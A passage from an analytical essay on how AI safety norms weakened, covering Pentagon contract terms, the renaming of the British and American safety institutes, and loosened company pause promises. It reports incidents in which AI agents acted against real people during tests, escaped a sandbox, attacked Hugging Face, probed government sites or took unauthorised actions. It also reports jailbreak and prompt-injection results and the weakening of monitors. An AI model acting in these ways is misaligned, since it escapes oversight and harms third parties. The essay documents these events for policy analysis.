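Even OpenAI's terms are not entirely certain. Contract papers released after a lawsuit include a clause calling for a model with "minimal refusal rates", Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. OpenAI says this was the department's draft and that the company rejected the clause. A government lawyer confirmed that the clause was in the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later.

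Most of the signatories had no limit to give up. The Next Web described them as having agreed to terms that Anthropic would not, which makes their concession sound larger than it was. Microsoft and Amazon had long worked with the military on classified systems, and Oracle was also an established supplier. Nvidia and Reflection were new to classified work, but as far as the public record shows, neither had ever refused military customers. Reflection had not released a model to the public. xAI, which reached its own deal in February, had never announced a ban on military work either.

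Of the companies in the May announcement, only OpenAI and Google had ever publicly ruled out military or weapons work, and both had dropped those rules more than a year earlier. The announcement therefore included no company that had newly abandoned such a rule. It also grouped deals that the companies had reached over more than two months, which made the change look more sudden than it was.

### Four explanations for the sequence

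The company changes fall into two groups. Four developers rewrote their public policies between January 2024 and February 2025, and suppliers accepted the department's contract terms in early 2026. Four explanations for these changes predict different dates and stated reasons.

| Explanation | What it predicts | 2024 to early 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Staggered changes that cite peers | Staggered, but no company cited another's change | Some appeals to peers, mostly in defence of limits |
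| Common shock | Changes clustered after one event | Spread over almost 13 months | Within four months of Hegseth's order |
| Revenue | Changes that follow contracts on offer | Largest awards came later | New terms and new work came together |
| Better models | Changes that follow new military usefulness | Plausible for language models | Does not explain the shared wording |

The usual alternative to a cascade is a common shock, in which everyone responds to the same event rather than to one another. Granovetter borrows Max Weber's example of people who put up their umbrellas when a shower starts because of the rain, not because others do. A common shock is hard to identify in the first group of changes, which came at intervals of about five, five and three months. OpenAI deleted its ban on 10 January 2024, Anthropic's exceptions took effect on 6 June, Meta made its announcement on 4 November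 and Google withdrew its list on 4 February 2025. Meta acted the day before the presidential election, so the result cannot explain the first three changes. It might help to explain Google's, which came two weeks after Trump took office. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza had both begun before any of the four companies acted, and no cluster of changes followed the start of either war.

The staggered dates are more consistent with imitation, but the companies' stated reasons do not support it. OpenAI talked about clarity, Anthropic about the needs of governments, Meta about China, and Google about global competition. None of them mentioned a rival's new policy, but this is weak evidence against imitation, since few companies would admit to weakening a rule because a competitor had. OpenAI and Google did use nearly the same phrase about democracies leading in AI, though both could have picked it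 up in Washington.

Revenue explains more of the changes than one company following another does. The week after OpenAI's change, The Information pointed out that the narrower rule could open up the lucrative defence market, and that the Pentagon had set up a task force on generative AI the previous August. But the biggest known awards to these developers came in July 2025, after all four companies had changed their rules, so the companies were mostly acting on the prospect of contracts. Revenue explains Meta's change less well, because Meta was giving its models away.

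The task force is also evidence for the fourth explanation, because the Pentagon had little reason to study language models until they became useful. Better models can explain why OpenAI and Anthropic began to consider military customers. They explain Google's decision less well, since Google had known since Project Maven that its software could help find targets, yet kept its refusal for more than six years. It is also hard to say when the models became useful. According to the May announcement, more than 1.3 million staff had used the department's AI portal in five months, but that does not show how much the models help in war.

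The most likely explanation for the first group is that better models created a market and each company changed its rules to enter it. Imitation may have made the later changes easier, but there is little direct evidence that it did.

The second group has a clearer cause. The department had been seeking broader terms from its main technology suppliers since late 2025, and Hegseth's January order made "any lawful use" a standard demand. Lawfare traces the conflict with Anthropic to that order, although the talks had begun earlier. xAI, OpenAI and Google all reached deals before Hegseth's July deadline. The wording did not come from a supplier. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Anthropic's original contract had no such clause, that such explicit language is unusual in defence contracts, and that the department asked for it later. The contracts' similarity is therefore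 not evidence that the suppliers copied one another.

Google signed during the war with Iran, but the department had made its demand before the war began. The demand did not come entirely from outside the industry, though. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, warns that industry leaders are taking on a larger role in policy on buying and testing technology in which they have a financial stake.

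The effects of revenue and of the department's demand are almost impossible to separate in 2026, because a company accepted the terms in the same document that gave it the work. The July 2025 contracts had also given four developers a head start. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reported that prototypes built under those contracts became the basis of the tools on classified networks. Companies that accepted the new terms also gained users. In August, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that xAI's and OpenAI's chatbots had joined Google's on the portal.

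Money was not the only consideration, however. In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, according to Tom's Hardware. Google might not have won, and the sum is small for Google, but a company interested only in defence revenue would probably have stayed in.

Imitation may still have played a part, and the department seems to have tried to use it. After the break with Anthropic, it sped up its talks with other developers, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026). Warren's letter quotes a New York Times report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its reservations. In terms of Granovetter's model, the department was increasing the number of firms that had moved while penalising the one that had not. This did not work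 on Anthropic, and by September the department was about to finish moving its classified AI work to other suppliers, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

OpenAI's agreement may have influenced Google more. OpenAI asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company, and said it hoped its amended contract would "create a pathway for other labs". Two months later Google signed a contract that reportedly allowed broad lawful use and included language on the same two subjects, surveillance and autonomous weapons. Google defended the contract by citing a "private and public sector consensus" against such uses without appropriate human oversight. If Google was following OpenAI, it copied the stated limits as well as the concession on lawful use. Both companies at least still treated those limits as something a responsible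 developer should have.

### What so few companies cannot show

A threshold model, in which each firm changes its policy once a certain number of others have, can fit any sequence of dates. If a researcher sorts six firms by the date each changed its policy and assigns them thresholds of 0 through 5 in that order, the model reproduces the history perfectly. Granovetter calls this "tautological". A real test would estimate thresholds from the characteristics of one group and then predict what another group will do. Granovetter describes an attempt by David Dozier, who used data from 18 Korean villages to work out which women adopted family planning early, then tested his predictions on five other villages. Researchers can't test the American AI industry this way because there is no second one to compare with their predictions.

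There are also fewer useful cases than companies on the list. Granovetter regards his model as effectively falsified where most people would either act alone or never act, because their behaviour does not depend on anyone else's. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle sold to the military regardless of what the AI developers did, and Anthropic has so far kept its last two limits even though its main rivals signed. In the first group of changes, OpenAI moved first, so the possible followers are Anthropic, Meta and Google. In the second group, the only possible followers are OpenAI and Google, and OpenAI signed four days after the news of xAI's deal, when its own negotiations must already have been well advanced.

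Some refusals may be unknown, because the department announces the companies that sign and a firm that quietly declined would not appear in any list. Warren asked Hegseth whether talks with other developers had failed, and whether he had offered any of the eight signatories terms that he had not offered Anthropic. The Intercept is still waiting for the other companies' classified contracts. Those contracts could show whether Google took its wording from OpenAI, but not whether Google would have signed without OpenAI's example.

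## The safety institutes of the United Kingdom and the United States

The British and American safety institutes date from late 2023, and their job was to test advanced AI models for dangers. They had no limits on military customers to relax. The norm behind them was that a government should do this testing with its own experts and tell the public what it finds. The British institute has since changed its name once and the American one twice. Renaming an institute is easy, so it is weak evidence that a norm has changed. What the staff test, how much money they have, whether they publish and whom they answer to matter more.

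### Britain replaces "safety" with "security"

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* describes a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on problems such as the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. It also presents as an addition the institute's plan to assess advanced models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence. But in a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days after his announcement, Kyle (2025) described the laboratory as an existing partner with which the institute would "continue to work closely".

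Kyle also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". That is mostly true, but when Rishi Sunak's government launched the institute in November 2023, it promised to examine the whole range of risks, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. Kyle removed the mildest part of that range, but told Parliament that other programmes in his department would deal with bias, including one that funds technical fixes for discrimination.

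The AI Security Institute continued to study some of AI's effects on society. In October 2026, its website featured a large experimental study, published in *Science*, of how chatbots persuade people, a subject closely related to misinformation.

The February press release does not mention loss of control, the danger that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it. Its examples are all of people misusing AI: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse. Of the release's omissions, this one would have mattered most for AI safety, and someone who read only the release could reasonably have concluded that the government had dropped the subject. But Kyle raised it in both his letter and his statement. Citing an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, he warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" and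 said the institute would be critical to understanding them.

Explaining the change, Kyle told the committee that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body. He also pointed to a "clear upward trend" over 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. The press release also discussed economic growth at length, and on the same day the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. But that agreement belonged to a separate unit, and the institute's remit did not include promoting British companies or making life easier for developers. Kyle cited a security threat, as norm revisionists do, but as a reason to test more models. He instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing them "wherever they come from, open or closed".

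### What the British institute has done since

The institute's work since its change of name suggests that it has not dropped AI safety in the older sense. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund that began with £15 million for alignment research. Such research has little to do with catching criminals, and an institute concerned only with misuse would have had no reason to fund it.

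The institute has also kept studying whether people can supervise AI agents. One common safeguard is to have a second model read an agent's actions and written reasoning, and block anything harmful. In May 2026 the institute predicted that the properties that make this monitoring possible would weaken, and it then tracked them while testing new models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported on 2 December that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected, and that "alignment is not solved".

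The day before, the AI Security Institute had published its results on network attacks in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute had built a simulated company network in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity authority. The network had strong security controls, and the testers had not planted a way in. Both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run, whereas OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and that the cybersecurity centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

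The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The institute also ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so ordinary customers could not get the same results. When a model's weights are secret, only its developer can arrange a test without safeguards, so OpenAI must have cooperated closely with the institute, which has no power to demand it.

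In August 2026 the institute also disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had used their internet access to take sustained action against real people, well outside their task. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and, before resuming most of its work, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The incident was embarrassing for an organisation that advises others on containment, and the decision to publish it is a reasonable sign that the norm of openness survived the change of name.

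On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, about the prospect of AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement. The institute believed, with high uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them. It said that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much stronger systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the institute will propose international standards for the G20 group of large economies to discuss, and other countries may use its expertise.

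In October 2026 the British government announced an additional £120 million for the institute's testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The other security measures in the package dealt with biological threats and cyber defence. A new biosecurity laboratory will receive £100 million, plus up to £200 million in credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The credits are useful to the laboratory, but they also mean that the government is accepting a large benefit from two companies whose products it is supposed to examine critically.

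The institute still lacks authority. In November 2024 Kyle said he would legislate to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and to turn the institute into an independent public body. Two years later it is still a directorate of the science department, and Burnham has only asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help. The failure to deliver the binding powers Kyle promised was a bigger loss for AI safety than his removal of the word "safety" from the institute's name. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that the institute was treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder. The institute has to stay on good terms with the companies because it depends on them for access, and a campaign to regulate them might put that access at risk.

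### The American institute becomes a centre

The American institute was already concerned with national security before Donald Trump returned to office. It was, and still is, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency of the Commerce Department. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. It tested two of them jointly with the British institute and published the results. That November it set up a task force with the defence and energy departments and other agencies to study AI's risks to national security.

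Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced on 3 June 2025 that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) quotes him as complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The complaint did not fit the institute, which had no power to censor or regulate anyone. Lutnick was accusing his predecessors of using national security as a false excuse for making rules. This is close to the opposite of what officials argued about torture, when Gonzales cited a new threat as the reason for loosening a rule.

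He still kept much of the old work. The centre would continue to reach voluntary agreements with developers, test their models and write guidelines. It would work with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others on evaluation methods. Its tests would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

"Demonstrable" could mean risks that a laboratory can measure, which is a sensible limit for a measurement agency, or risks that have already appeared. The second meaning would exclude most of what worried the founders of the safety institutes, since the point of early testing is to find dangers before they cause harm. Lutnick did not name loss of control. He did mention "covert, malicious behavior", but as something to look for in adversaries' systems, although an American model could behave that way too. By late 2026 the distinction mattered less,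 because several AI agents had acted against their operators' intentions in well-documented incidents, which made loss of control demonstrable in either sense.

Some of the centre's tasks were entirely about competition. It was to assess foreign AI systems, their adoption and "the state of international AI competition", guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. These duties are in tension with testing, because if the centre found a serious flaw in an American model, a foreign regulator might use the finding to justify the kind of rule that the centre was supposed to oppose. The British institute's remit contains no such conflict.

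The centre's September 2025 study of DeepSeek combined the two purposes. It compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on 19 benchmarks and found that the Chinese models performed worse and were much less secure. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. When testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, that model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These safety findings are useful to anyone deciding which model to install, but Lutnick presented them as proof of American dominance and a warning against relying on foreign AI.

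The British institute also tests Chinese models, but presents its results in less nationalistic terms. It found that two recent open models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, were four to seven months behind the leading closed models at cyberattacks, a smaller gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. Publicising the narrower gap suggests that the institute's purpose is not to advertise Western superiority.

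The American centre also examined American products. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the centre's staff had found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them to take over the systems the agent was using, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. This was the work a safety institute was meant to do, and it happened three months after Lutnick removed "safety" from the centre's name.

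Work on chemistry shows similar continuity. The institute agreed on a research partnership with Scale AI in February 2025, before the first renaming, and the partnership's first product appeared in October 2026, after the second. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that someone could use for good or ill, such as how to carry out a synthesis that might yield either a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale tested about 30 leading models. They usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use, and they did not become more cautious as the risk rose relative to the benefit. Scale chose chemistry because the government asked for it.

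NIST's consortium, a group of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations that advised the institute, changed in a more political way. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST, in a new cooperative agreement, had deleted references to AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the skills it expected of members and had asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". NIST renamed the consortium in May 2026, but the agreement is better evidence of a change in direction because it concerned the consortium's work. The Trump administration replaced one concern about bias with another, whereas Britain narrowed its institute's work by telling it to leave questions of bias alone.

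### Trouble in 2026

The American centre has since become much weaker. A new director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned three months after the government selected him, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). Since then, the head of NIST has also been running the centre. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports other departures but gives no figure.

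The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Congress gave the institute the same amount in its first budget, in 2024, so Trump did not cut it. But AI systems have since become far more capable, and testing them properly has become more demanding, so the unchanged budget has in effect shrunk.

The most important change is that the centre has stopped publishing its evaluations. Members of Congress began asking why in August 2026, and in November the White House did not answer specific questions about it. A detailed account of how a model breaks into networks may help attackers, which could justify withholding the evaluations, but the British institute has the same problem and still publishes its main findings. Scale, rather than the centre, announced DualChem. NIST has continued with other work, and in July it launched a platform that uses exclusive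 data to grade models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political staff could soften or bury findings that industry dislikes. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Britain's experience suggests that closeness alone is not the problem. Until September the British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute still published, and Burnham cited its warning as a reason for international rules. The American arrangement is more worrying because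 it is informal and the centre has gone quiet.

That autumn, after Trump's order on the term "super intelligence", the centre was renamed a second time, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, notes that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. The renaming seems to have changed almost nothing else. NIST has retitled its web page on its AI work *Super intelligence* (2017), but the page still lists the agency's voluntary guide to handling AI's dangers under its old name, the AI Risk Management Framework. When Trump announced the new term, he also backed self-regulation by the industry, according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026). His administration has not explained how it will check whether companies keep to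 the voluntary safety pact he requested that month, although the centre could do the checking.

Congress may yet write the centre into law, which would stop a president from abolishing it by order, though not from neglecting it. In June 2026 the science committee of the House of Representatives approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, that would do this and authorise money for the centre, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). OpenAI has also asked policymakers for more funding and support for the centre.

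### The international network

The institutes' international network also dropped the word "safety" from its name. Nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The United States remained a member, and the new name was one that a government hostile to regulation could accept. Measurement had always been most of what the institutes had in common, since none of them could tell a company in another country what to do.

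### Erosion, narrowing or protection

These changes may mean that the institutes have abandoned their purpose, narrowed it to severe risks they can measure, or taken more acceptable names so that safety work could continue under new governments. The comparison below shows what changed and what stayed the same.

| Feature | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Named at launch → excluded | Fairness → "ideological bias" |
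| Misuse for weapons and cyberattacks | Covered throughout | Covered throughout |
| Loss of control | Covered throughout | Not named in the 2025 remit |
| Rivalry with other countries | No stated task | Assess rivals, resist foreign regulation |
| Yearly budget | About $80 million, and rising | $10 million throughout |
| Power to compel companies | None throughout | None throughout |
| Published evaluations | Continuing | Continued after June 2025, later stopped |

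In Britain, the evidence favours a slight narrowing of the institute's remit over an erosion of safety norms. The institute lost a subject that had never been central to its work and kept the one that most worries safety researchers. It now has more money and a larger role in foreign policy. Kyle promised binding powers only three months before he renamed the institute, so the missing legislation did not weaken an established norm of compulsory testing, though an advocate of the erosion reading could still cite it.

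The protective reading is harder to test because it concerns motives that nobody would announce. Kyle's assurance that the institute would not deal with free speech would have pleased an American administration that regarded such work as censorship. He gave it days after both governments attended the Paris AI summit, but the timing is only suggestive. Labour had already been in power for seven months and had shown no wish to close the institute, so it is unclear what British staff would have needed protection from.

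It is more plausible that the change of name protected the institute in the United States, at least in effect. Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI, and a body called the AI Safety Institute was an obvious target for a government that disliked the phrase. Under its new name the centre kept finding flaws in American products for some time, and a Republican could sponsor a bill to make it permanent. Nothing suggests that Lutnick meant to protect it, though, since he described the change as a break with the past. The protection also didn't last. By the second half of 2026 the centre had neither a permanent leader nor a public record of new evaluations, and erosion best fits that stage.

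The motives also differed. Security mattered more in Britain, where the institute's new tasks concerned weapons, crime and defence, and talk of growth had little effect on its work. In the United States, competitiveness mattered more. Lutnick promised to free innovators from rules and gave the testing centre the job of resisting foreign ones. Security concerns mainly explain why he kept some of its earlier work. Officials who doubted the rest of AI safety still wanted to know whether a model could help someone build a chemical weapon, so the centre still had a purpose after its original name became a liability.

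## Company promises to pause dangerous development

Neither safety institute can order a company to stop, so in practice developers decide for themselves whether to halt work on a dangerous model. In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to stop under certain conditions. Both have since loosened those promises, although the Pentagon had little reason to want them removed, because they dealt with catastrophic risk and put no limits on military customers.

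### How a pause promise works

In a pause promise, a company sets a capability threshold and the safeguards it must have ready when a model reaches it. If the safeguards are missing, the company must stop training, or hold the model back, until they are ready. One threshold might be the ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. The matching safeguards would be filters that block such help and enough security to stop thieves from copying the model's weights.

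Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. It described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above mostly undefined, planning to add detail once it knew more about the models they would cover. In May 2025 it began using level 3 safeguards, which include software that screens conversations for dangerous chemistry and biology, and it found the cost reasonable. The promise led Anthropic to build protections but apparently never required it to pause development.

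It turned out to be hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the evidence stayed ambiguous, partly because stronger models come out before such studies finish. A company can add filters as a precaution on ambiguous evidence, as Anthropic did, but it would find it much harder to justify halting its main business.

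### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its 2023 trial framework with the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers three kinds of capability that could lead to severe harm. OpenAI wrote in a post about the update that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements".

OpenAI said it would make the adjustment only after confirming that the risks had changed and judging that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards at "a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

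Such an exception makes sense if what matters is how much danger one company adds. If another company already sells an unfiltered model that explains how to make nerve agents, OpenAI protects few people by holding back its own. But the exception also gives the least careful developer influence over everyone else's standards. OpenAI's conditions limit that influence, though OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the exception when it appeared.

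The clause applies to any rival developer, American or foreign. OpenAI justified it by citing "shifts in the frontier landscape", not a threat to the country.

### Anthropic drops its unilateral promise

Anthropic's original policy went further. Its safety levels, as quoted by PC Gamer, implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" whenever its AI advanced faster than it could put the necessary safety procedures in place. In October 2024 Anthropic changed the policy to require a new full assessment after six months of improvements to a model instead of three, but it kept its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

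The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 and does not include that commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards are among its recommendations for the industry, about which Anthropic wrote, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

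Anthropic's recommendations for developers and its own promises differ most for the most capable systems, such as a model that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. It recommends that the developer of such a model make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises to do ambitious security research, keep records of all critical development work and systematically test how its models behave. It says it can't guarantee the safety of AI this advanced on its own.

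Anthropic replaced its general promise to halt with more disclosure. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and outside experts must review the report in some cases. It also publishes safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and grades its own progress towards them.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the catastrophic risk, in which case it will wait until it can match them. The first promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, and Amodei wrote in November that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second depends on competitors acting first, and if every developer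 waited for all the others, nobody would act. Similarly, no riot starts in Granovetter's model if each person will join only after everyone else has.

Anthropic's main reason for the change was "a collective action problem". It argued that if one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that the political climate had turned against regulation and that one company might be unable to implement some of the strictest safeguards alone. As an example, it cited RAND's finding that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

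A company executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

The collective action problem is real, but Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the promise until that situation arose, or written a narrow exception as OpenAI had done. Anthropic answered that the alternative was to define the higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily comply, and that it preferred to admit the difficulty before reaching them. That is more honest than keeping an empty rule, but it also means Anthropic withdrew the promise before keeping it could have required much sacrifice.

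Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some no longer trusted any lab's safety commitments. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, feared a feedback loop, arguing in its *AI Safety Newsletter #69* that looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives companies a further reason to loosen them.

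The promise to pause has weakened, but another part of the norm, the duty to explain how a company manages risk, has begun to pass into law. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. According to Anthropic, governments there have started to require developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

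### The November statement and Amodei's answer

The Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public attack on Anthropic, on 18 November 2026, just before the company's shares began trading. The signatories say that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to court investors, staff and the public even though it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that it "is not a safe AI company".

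The coalition was unusually broad, including both safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). Christopher Kutz also signed; his account of how the norm against torture gave way informs the idea of norm regress. In its announcement, the Center for AI Safety named the February change as one of its main charges, along with the pursuit of self-improving AI and lobbying to weaken safety bills.

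Anthropic did weaken its pledges, but the charge that it did so quietly is unfair. It published the new policy with a long explanation and a record of earlier versions. This was an open challenge to a safety norm, much more so than OpenAI's deletion of its ban on military use in 2024.

Anthropic does not seem to have replied to the statement directly. The closest thing to a reply was *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published twelve days later. Amodei admitted "many mistakes" but wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He argued that halting AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that companies needed to slow down. He proposed a federal law with mandatory risk assessments, independent testing and a speed limit on self-improving AI, and said states should be free to go further. The proposal addresses part of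 the lobbying charge but doesn't establish what Anthropic had lobbied for before.

Amodei offered less on self-improvement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Amodei wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try only 14 days.

### What the companies did in 2026

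Both companies did slow down in 2026, after loosening the promises that might have required it.

| When | Company | What it held back | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | Anthropic | Some training | Claude's unauthorised actions |
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Attack on Hugging Face; a model's possible hacking ability |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access |
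| Late September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests |
| Late November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Time to secure its weights and improve alignment |

The August pause came closest to the original idea, because a capability threshold played a part in OpenAI's decision to slow down. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes how an unreleased OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox, a sealed test environment. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the incident at Hugging Face, an AI start-up that OpenAI's agents had attacked, and to early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking in OpenAI's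 framework.

The September pause covered more work. OpenAI announced it hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching federal websites over the summer. In one case, they posted freely available Securities and Exchange Commission information elsewhere on the internet without being asked. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. By November, frontier training ran without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

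Around the same time, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026), from the newsletter Moveable Feed, called this one of the clearest recent cases of a company slowing down because it could not trust a model's behaviour. Giving up a product launch is a more visible sacrifice than a short break in training, but OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

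Anthropic's summer pause also followed incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company required reassigned teams to meet security criteria before returning to their usual work. No incident prompted the November delay, however. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reported that Amodei said Anthropic might extend the delay and called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Yet Nolan reports that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. One morning's trading proves little, but investors did not treat the delay as a disaster. The announcement was also conveniently timed, soon after the share sale and the critics' statement.

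These decisions are evidence that developers still think they should stop when they cannot control a model, but weaker evidence that they will stop when doing so would seriously harm the company. One of OpenAI's two pauses lasted about two weeks and the other eleven days, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to resume. Unlike a promise made in advance, which can bind a company when it would prefer to continue, a voluntary pause depends on what the company's leaders want at the time.

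OpenAI has since proposed something closer to a rule. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper described a full safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation, as an aspiration. By December OpenAI was asking rival labs to agree on common thresholds, arguing that a company that holds back alone can fall behind. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI left open where the first threshold would be and how a developer would pass the check.

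### Rival companies and rival countries

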